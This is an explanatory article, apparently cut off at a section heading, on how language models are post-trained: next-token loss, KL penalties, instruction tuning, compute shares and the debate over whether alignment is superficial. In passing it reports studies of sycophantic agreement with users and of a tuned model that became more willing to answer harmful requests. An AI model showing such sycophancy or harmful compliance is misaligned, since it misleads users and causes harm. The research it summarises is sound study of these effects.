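# Instruction tuning, RLHF and automatic verifiers: post-training language models and image and video generators

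## What a pre-trained model does and what post-training adds

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one in two broad phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from the web, books and code. In post-training, which is usually much shorter, developers adjust the network to respond to requests the way they want. The two best-known post-training methods are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns from people's judgements about which response is better. More recently, developers have added a method in which a program, rather than a person, checks the output, for instance by running code that the model wrote, and the model gets a reward when the check passes. Image and video generators also go through pre-training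 and some post-training, but it is less clear how far developers can use automatic checks to train them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Pre-training runs real documents through the network and computes a loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next in the document. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Pre-training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats these steps with more text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts the usual total at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

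A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It is good at predicting how a document continues, and it processes a request as another document to continue. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its 2020 model GPT-3, it compared the two in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.", GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT explained the moon landing in an answer that begins "People went to the moon".

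GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction, even though it looks obtuse. A bare line like this on a web page could easily come from a worksheet or a list of writing exercises, where another exercise would come next. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so once the model has written a second request, the text looks even more like a list and a third request becomes more likely.

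*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives more examples. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. Given a question about some Python code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. Given the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it continued with "What can you learn from socks?" Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts by hand, but not the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. So the base model can often answer, but it doesn't reliably treat the prompt as the start of a document that contains an answer. Adding a prefix that makes an answer the natural continuation helps a good deal. To find the best prefix for the baseline, two of the paper's authors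 competed, spending an hour each.

The difference between a base model and a post-trained one can be much smaller than the moon-landing example suggests. Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from it. The base model writes "George W. Bush" and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 names Bush in a full sentence, adds his dates in office and stops. Both outputs contain the right fact, and post-training visibly changed the form of the reply and where it ends.

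### Policies, sampling and KL divergence

Most work on post-training describes the model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, as a product:

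$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the output tokens in order. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the output tokens before it. Post-training changes $\theta$, which changes the probability of every possible output.

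Sampling from this distribution means picking a token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again to get the next distribution. This is why the same prompt can give different replies. Users and developers control the randomness with a number called the temperature. The system raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at temperature 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, but it doesn't change their order or the model's weights.

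To say how far post-training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before the current stage, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the log-probability the new policy gives an output minus the log-probability the reference gives it, averaged over outputs drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

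Suppose a model can respond to a question in only two ways, with an answer or with another question. The base model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 and the other question 0.8. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the post-trained model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Swapping the two models gives 1.36, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

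If the base model in the example had given the answer a probability of only 0.001, moving it to 0.9 would produce a divergence of 5.9, about five times as much. With the example's original probabilities, a policy that always answered and never asked another question would have a divergence of only ln 5, or 1.61. Dropping an old behaviour entirely therefore adds a limited amount of divergence, while taking up a behaviour that the reference almost never showed adds much more. RLHF uses a KL penalty, which is proportional to this divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point. This implies that the penalty does more to prevent strange new outputs than to prevent a loss of variety.

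Developers use sampled outputs to estimate the divergence because there are too many possible texts to sum over. Ouyang and colleagues applied their penalty token by token.

### The stages of training

Current pipelines usually run in this order:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens and picks up most of its knowledge and fluency.
2. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses to instructions written by people or by other models.
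3. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between outputs, either through RLHF, which first trains a reward model to predict what people prefer, or through a shortcut such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model.
4. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and an automatic verifier rewards the outputs that meet the stated requirement.

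The 2022 scheme was shorter, with three steps. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Lambert calls this the template for much of what followed.

Zhao and colleagues describe how recent systems have extended that template into chains of many stages. These chains mix fixed datasets with feedback on outputs the model has just generated, and they often train one model on the outputs of another. Developers now have to choose the order of the stages and account for how one stage can undo the effects of another.

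Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows such a chain clearly because the institute released the data and intermediate models for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report three stages before post-training: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a further stage on long documents. SFT, DPO and RLVR follow. Post-training also uses far more data than it once did. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies the 7-billion-parameter versions, the SFT stage of the reasoning model alone used about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other language models. DPO then used about 200,000 pairs. One branch of the family, however, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

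Midtraining makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear. In the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, instruction data make up 6.1% of the tokens, and step-by-step reasoning traces make up about another 8%. Together they contain more than 14 billion tokens of tasks followed by responses. Ettinger and colleagues removed the special markers that separate speakers in chat data and joined the messages with blank lines, so the material looks like ordinary text. To help choose the mix, they also briefly instruction-tuned candidate models and checked whether the gains remained.

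Other recipes go further in using post-training data before post-training begins. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a small research model whose pre-training data included instruction-following examples. The model then went through about 100 billion tokens of midtraining formatted as instructions and responses, with the loss counted only on the responses. This stage was effectively instruction tuning, and it used about half as many tokens as the 210-billion-token pre-training run before it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports midtraining on up to 500 billion tokens that include records of models carrying out software tasks with tools. With identical SFT afterwards, this midtraining raised the larger of two Nemotron models from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE, a hard software-engineering benchmark. Natural software data without those records helped much less. The researchers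 acknowledge that they did not try spending the same number of tokens on longer pre-training or longer SFT, so the experiment can't show that midtraining is the best place for such data. They still plan to move more post-training data, including chat data, into midtraining.

A base model of 2026 may therefore have seen billions of tokens of instructions and responses, and it will often answer a question where GPT-3 would have added another question to the list. How much post-training appears to contribute depends on what the base model was trained on. If a developer keeps the midtraining data private, outsiders cannot tell how much of a later improvement came from that data rather than from post-training.

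### How much compute each phase takes

Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Instruction tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of the pre-training compute. These figures cover only the two final training runs, and exclude the separate reward model, the experimental runs and the contractors' work. OpenAI argued that because the procedure uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, it has little room to teach anything new and mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

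Post-training's share of compute was at times even smaller. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pre-training for this Chinese open-weight model and only 5,000 of post-training, about 0.2%. That figure leaves out the training of the company's R1 series, though DeepSeek-V3 acquired part of its reasoning ability by learning from those models' outputs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

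Post-training took a still larger share of the compute for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed about 47 days for all of its base training and about 9 for post-training. The 9 days overstate the compute used, because post-training rarely occupied the whole cluster and some days went to evaluation and crashes. The team then continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. That extension alone used about 4,700 GPU-days, or 11% of the roughly 43,000 used for base training.

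Reinforcement learning's share of GPU time overstates its share of computation, because it spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in its cost estimates that pre-training runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at 5 to 20%. If the Olmo extension ran at half the efficiency of pre-training, its share of computation would be nearer 5% than 11%. That is still far above DeepSeek-V3's 0.2% in late 2024, and the sums of money are no longer small. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger model at 2.6 million dollars, close to the 2.75 million that the whole of Olmo 3 32B would cost at market rates. Generating outputs took 43.8% of the money, updating the model 43.5%, and grading the outputs 12.7%.

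OpenAI's 2022 argument, that post-training's small share of the budget suggests it can't teach new abilities, is therefore weaker now that the share is larger. The larger share doesn't prove, though, that post-training does teach them.

### Diffusion and flow models

Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps rather than producing it token by token. To train a diffusion model, developers mix a known amount of noise into an image and train a network to estimate that noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often tens of times, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. The broad layout tends to settle early and the fine texture late. In a flow model, the network instead predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which each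 value should move on a path from noise to image, and the system follows that path in small steps. In both kinds of model, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network receives at every step along with the noisy image. This is called conditioning, and the network learns to use the vectors by training on captioned images. Video generators commonly denoise many frames together so that objects stay consistent between frames. An image or video generator is still a policy, a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, and sampling and KL divergence mean the same for it as for a language model. However, the probability of a finished image is not a simple product of token probabilities and takes a lot of computation to calculate, so methods built for text need some adapting.

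## Instruction tuning and what it changes

Instruction tuning keeps the pre-training objective of predicting the next token, so the new behaviour has to come from the examples and how developers format them. Researchers agree that this works but disagree about whether it gives the model much beyond a style of answering.

### The procedure

Developers first choose prompts. The best prompts resemble the tasks people will use the finished model for, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training. Developers then get a response to each prompt from a person or another model.

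A chat template then turns each pair into a single sequence of tokens. It wraps every message in special tokens that mark where the message starts, where it ends and which role it belongs to. The roles are traditionally "system" for standing instructions from the developer, such as today's date or a persona, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. When someone later uses the model, the software lays out the conversation in the same format and adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then continues the document, as it did in pre-training, but the continuation is now always a reply. When the model generates the closing marker, the software stops generation and shows the reply to the user.

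Developers then train the model on these sequences and compute the loss only on the response tokens, a practice called prompt masking. The prompt still affects every prediction the model makes about the response, but the model gets no training signal for predicting the prompt itself. In a conversation with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the last assistant reply, while others include all of the assistant's replies.

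Developers adjust the weights in smaller steps during instruction tuning than in pre-training, because the dataset is small and the model is already good. The RLHF Book puts the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each step, at a tenth to a hundredth of the pre-training value. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning.

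Finally, developers select a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. They often train with several learning rates and keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out evaluations.

### The loss

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define the objective as the average negative log-probability of the responses given their instructions. Written out token by token, for $k$ examples with instructions $x_i$ and responses $y_i$ of $T_i$ tokens, it is

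$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1})$$

For example, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might have a response of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. If the base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it, their losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 4.61 before rounding. The probability of the whole response is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its negative logarithm is also 4.61. If tuning raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.26 and the model gives this exact response 77% of the time.

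Half of the original loss in this example comes from the closing marker. The base model assigned a fair probability to the answer but a low probability to the text stopping there.

The tokens that the model predicts worst have the most influence on training. The network gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. This is −0.9 for the closing marker above, −0.5 for the full stop, and only −0.01 for a token that the model already expects with a probability of 0.99. Training on a demonstration therefore mostly changes the model where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written.

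Prompt masking is a convention, and there is some evidence against it. Shi and colleagues (2024), cited by Hewitt and colleagues, found that computing the loss on the instruction as well as the response gave better results.

### Where the examples come from

Early instruction datasets such as FLAN (Wei and colleagues, 2021) and T0 (Sanh and colleagues, 2021) added written instructions to public benchmarks for tasks like classification, question answering and translation. This takes little work because the answers already exist. However, researchers tend to build public datasets for tasks that a program can score, such as classifying the sentiment of a film review, which few people ask an assistant to do. Hewitt and colleagues write that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, attention moved to datasets that reflect what users might want.

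The responses can come from people or from models. Human demonstrations are expensive, especially long ones. In Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes new instructions and responses, starting from a small set of human-written examples. Stanford's Alpaca project (2023) used 52,000 instruction-response pairs from one of OpenAI's models to tune Meta's open-weight Llama, and the tuned model followed instructions surprisingly well for the time.

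Model-written data has since largely replaced human-written data. The RLHF Book reports that human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples gave state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks.

Developers also have to choose between a large dataset and a small, carefully selected one. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes diverging views on how much data instruction tuning needs. People disagree partly because they measure different things. The RLHF Book says that small, focused datasets can do well for general chat, but that a strong all-round model needs about a million prompts, after which returns diminish quickly. Hewitt and colleagues note that the larger datasets, which tend to give better results, often include step-by-step reasoning and other behaviour that researchers think is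 rare in pre-training data. A few hundred answers to everyday questions won't teach a model to work through mathematics problems.

### InstructGPT's supervised step

Ouyang and colleagues had 12,725 training prompts for InstructGPT's supervised step. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and customers of OpenAI's API supplied the other 1,430. The team needed contractors because people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which didn't follow them well. Some of the contractors' prompts were tasks they invented, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Others gave an instruction with several worked examples, and the team made multiple training examples from the same instruction by varying which worked examples they included.

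The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts. Multiplying these averages by the number of prompts gives only about 620,000 response tokens for the training and validation sets together, roughly the length of a few long novels.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first epoch, which is normally a reason to stop, but they continued because human ratings of the outputs kept improving. They chose the final checkpoint by its reward model score because this predicted human ratings better than the loss did. The reward model was trained on contractors' rankings, so preference data influenced even the supervised model.

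Outputs can improve while the loss gets worse because the loss only measures how much probability the model gives to the response a contractor happened to write. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses and contractors write each one half the time. A model that gives each good response a probability of 0.4 and a bad response 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.14 for the good responses and 0.01 for the bad one, the average loss rises to 1.06, but the model now gives a good response 99% of the time instead of 80%. Ratings of single outputs would improve, and people would notice the drop in variety only if they sampled many responses to the same prompt.

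To compare their data with public task collections, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%, but InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the instruction data. When the comparison was with the supervised model, which had not gone through RLHF, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8%. The supervised model therefore won about 70% of these comparisons, despite being trained on roughly an eightieth as many examples.

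Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. They also suspect that public datasets lack variety in their inputs. The test favoured OpenAI's data, since the test prompts came from the same customer base as some of the training prompts, and OpenAI's labelers did the judging. So the comparison shows that matching the examples to the use matters and that a large number of examples doesn't make up for a mismatch, but not that demonstrations from contractors are better for every purpose.

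By 2025 the supervised stage used far more data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, it used 2.3 million worked solutions, about 180 times the number of InstructGPT's prompts. The RLHF Book gives the learning rate for Olmo 3's supervised stage as 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, at least five times the OLMo 2 value. The higher rate was workable partly because the developers packed several examples into each training sequence, which makes each batch effectively larger and the direction of each update less noisy. Later stages can now correct some of the noise in the instruction data, so the RLHF Book recommends putting the design of the whole pipeline ahead of perfecting any one stage.

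### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The FLAN project and similar studies tested whether instruction tuning carries over to new tasks by tuning a model on one set of public tasks and then giving it instructions for a different set. According to Ouyang and colleagues, these studies consistently found that tuning improved performance on the held-out tasks, with or without worked examples in the prompt. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) adds that the tuned models sometimes match or beat larger untuned ones.

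The models must therefore learn something more general than the training tasks. They might become more skilled, or they might only learn to treat a prompt as a request. On OpenAI's customer prompts, the FLAN and T0 models, trained on a million examples, did about as well as the original GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix.

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took this idea much further by tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully selected examples. Judges rated its responses as equal to or better than those of Google's Bard chatbot in 58% of cases. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment (here, instruction tuning and preference training) teaches it which format to use with people.

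A thousand examples can't contain much of what a model needs to know to answer arbitrary questions, so LIMA is good evidence that the knowledge in its answers came from pre-training. But judges in head-to-head comparisons respond to tone and layout as well as substance, and everyday questions rarely test a model's limits. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIMA tuning of the smaller Llama-2 7B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 3.7% to 5.8%, whereas Meta's Llama-2-Chat scored 23.0%. LIMA tuning taught the model to comply with requests but not when to refuse them, and its harmfulness score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 3.84 to 4.63. Llama-2-Chat, which had also gone through RLHF, scored 1.00.

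#### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise a response or begin a refusal. Words that carried facts usually matched. The differences shrank as a response went on.

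Llama-2-chat had gone through RLHF, but Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised tuning, so the pattern isn't an artefact of preference training.

However, the method helps the base model a good deal, because at every position the model is given the text that the chat model has already written, including the opening words that establish an answer is coming. The result shows that the base model's predictions would mostly match a good response once the response is under way, but not that the base model could have produced it alone.

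The few tokens that differ can also have a large effect. Llama-2-7b-chat's responses averaged 247 words. Even at one token per word, an average response has about 19 tokens outside the base model's top three, and any of them could send the text in a different direction. Hewitt and colleagues note that a weak chess engine might match a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to say which of the other moves to change, and how. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat solves a problem about the price of pastries by correctly adding 204, 160 and 330 to get 694. Their modified base model lays out the same steps but gets 894. The two solutions differ by one digit, so a token count would show near-perfect agreement even though the second answer is wrong.

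#### Prompting and indirect tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples before the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. They wrote the examples in the style of a chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, higher than the tuned Mistral-Instruct at 4.44. The smaller Llama-2 base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL and 2.90 with a plain template, both lower than the tuned Llama-2-Chat at 4.47.

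So a strong base model can act as an assistant if its prompt includes examples of how to respond. URIAL's scores are probably somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues designed its examples around a style that people and model judges are known to like. They accept that tuning may still be necessary for code, mathematics and agents that act over many steps.

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of the usual training signal a model needs. They tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted, so the training data didn't show which request each response answered. They also tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or solving mathematics problems, then gave them general requests. Another language model compared the outputs with those of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA, with a correction for length. A score of 50% would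 mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama-2-7B: wins against normal tuning | OLMo-7B: wins against normal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

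The models trained on responses alone came close to the normally tuned ones. Hewitt and colleagues explain this by showing that the base models could already match responses to instructions. Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a random response from the same dataset 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). But it gave all such responses too little probability to produce them. They also tested whether the role names in the chat template might explain the result. Replacing the words for user and assistant with the letters A and B lowered the Llama-2 score only from 43.3% to 41.8%.

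Models trained on one narrow task can still answer unrelated questions. A model trained only on mathematics problems answers a question about the names of US states with a sensible list, although it often adds the ending that its training data used for final answers. Chess was the only task that consistently failed to transfer, and the model trained on it answers almost everything with a chess game.

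Hewitt and colleagues then wrote rules by hand and multiplied the rules' probabilities by those of the untuned Llama-2-7B. The rules raise the probability of the closing marker as the response gets longer, lower the probability of words the response has already used, and change the probabilities of 15 other words by a fixed amount. Adding the rules raised the score from 2.4% to 24.4%, and removing any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no information about any request, so they could not have taught the model to answer one.

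These experiments make a strong case that a base model can already connect requests with answers and needs only a small change to start doing it. However, their standard for following instructions is low. The comparison model was itself instruction-tuned on only about 1,000 examples, and a model that scores 24% against it loses about three times out of four. Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three sample outputs they print for the rule-based model is a really good answer. Instruction data in pre-training could also explain part of the result. To check this, they included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately added such data, and it behaved much like Llama-2.

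### Testing the hypothesis

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of Llama-2's layers except the last, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. They then trained that layer to match the probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, which should change the model's choice of words but not the reasoning that leads up to it. Training the last layer alone recovered all of the chat model's improvement on harmful and toxic prompts, 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of its improvement on school mathematics. They conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

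Dividing style from substance at the boundary between the last layer and the earlier layers is questionable, because a base model might have an ability that shows only after a small change in an early layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They find that other ways of adapting a model reach higher scores with less added information than retraining the last layer.

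They propose measuring that information directly. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can run the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

The program $P$ may contain a prompt, some training examples along with code to fine-tune the model on them, or a set of weights to add to the model. All of these can be compared by their length in bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis here claims that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short programs and report the shortest they find.

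Some of these programs are very short. The largest model tested, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without adaptation, none of the pre-trained models scored above 29.6%. 545 bytes is too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems written in English, so that ability must already have been in the weights. The experiment used a copy of Olmo 3 from before midtraining, when its developers added instruction data, so that data can't explain the result.

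The results for post-training are more mixed. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits of added information to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas after post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the best achievable score also rose. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its 58.4% only with about 6.2 gigabytes of added information, roughly the size of the model itself, which is hard to call a superficial change.

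The search may have missed better programs for the pre-trained model, and the developers of both models had included the GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training. Both points weaken the evidence that post-training creates new abilities. Still, the strong form of the hypothesis, in which tuning only chooses a format, doesn't fit these results well. A more defensible claim is that a little tuning produces most of the improvement on many tasks, but the rest can take much more tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond similarly to earlier critics, who had found that performance keeps improving with more examples. They argue that the hypothesis needs a target score, and that reaching a high one may take a lot of information.

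Zhao and colleagues distinguish two effects of fine-tuning, which is more useful than separating style from knowledge. Fine-tuning can enable behaviour that the model would almost never have produced by itself, or it can change how often the model chooses among behaviours it already shows. For instance, a base model may be likely to produce each step of a long proof in the right context and still have almost no chance of producing them all in a row. Training on worked proofs would then give users a capability that is new in practice.

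Studies of model internals suggest that post-training changes mechanisms already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, lead a model to agree with a user's stated opinion. The ten strongest early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had an effect in the base model, but it was less than half as large, averaging 0.051 compared with 0.116 in the tuned model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares statements that both the base and the tuned version of a model treat as true. Tuning made the model's treatment of these statements as true more stable in 77.8% of comparisons, although the size and direction of the effect varied. Neither result isolates supervised tuning from the rest of post-training,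 but both suggest that training changes the network's internal processing and not only its choice of opening words.

### Imitation, forgetting and lower scores

If tuning mostly teaches a style of answering, a weak model trained on a strong model's outputs should acquire the strong model's style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, tuning open models on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT often gave disappointing results, and factual content depended on a strong base model. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis as a description of what imitation transfers. It also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, because much of that evidence comes from judges choosing between responses, and judges may mistake a confident style for a correct answer.

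Training raises the probability of every token in a demonstration, even when the demonstration contains a fact that the base model never learned. A model trained on many such examples could plausibly learn to state specific details whether or not it knows them. Demonstrations are also a poor way to teach facts if instruction tuning works by connecting instructions to knowledge already in the model and adds little new knowledge, as Ren and colleagues (2024) concluded from experiments cited in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025).

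Instruction tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. Lin and colleagues cite results from Wang and colleagues (2023), who tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama on several public instruction datasets. Tuning on Self-Instruct data lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3, and halved its score on a programming test. Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of public tasks, lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. It seems unlikely that the model lost nearly all of its ability to reason in a short fine-tuning run. The dataset may have trained it to give brief answers without working through the problem, a change of style that would greatly reduce correctness. In a smaller example from Lin and colleagues, the base Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answers that Facebook's parent company changed its name to Meta,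 while Mistral-Instruct answers that the name did not change.

More recent comparisons differ on how common such losses are. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models consistently beat their tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples. The largest gap was 32.67%, for Llama-3 70B. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the tuned models matched or beat the base models. Because the gap closed when the prompt changed, it is unlikely to reflect a loss of mathematical ability, and a single benchmark score is weak evidence about what tuning did. Base models also did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations.

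*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about real-world statistical distributions, reports the opposite pattern. In every family it compared, the tuned model scored at least as high as the base model overall, and on several tasks tuning raised the score from zero. Scores fell on a few tasks for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. Some of the tuned models had gone through RLHF after their supervised stage, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

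## Training on human preferences, step by step

RLHF needs people who can tell which of two results is better, whereas instruction tuning needs people or models that can write good responses. Researchers developed RLHF for tasks where nobody could demonstrate the behaviour or write a rule for it, and later applied it to language models.

### From simulated robots to summaries

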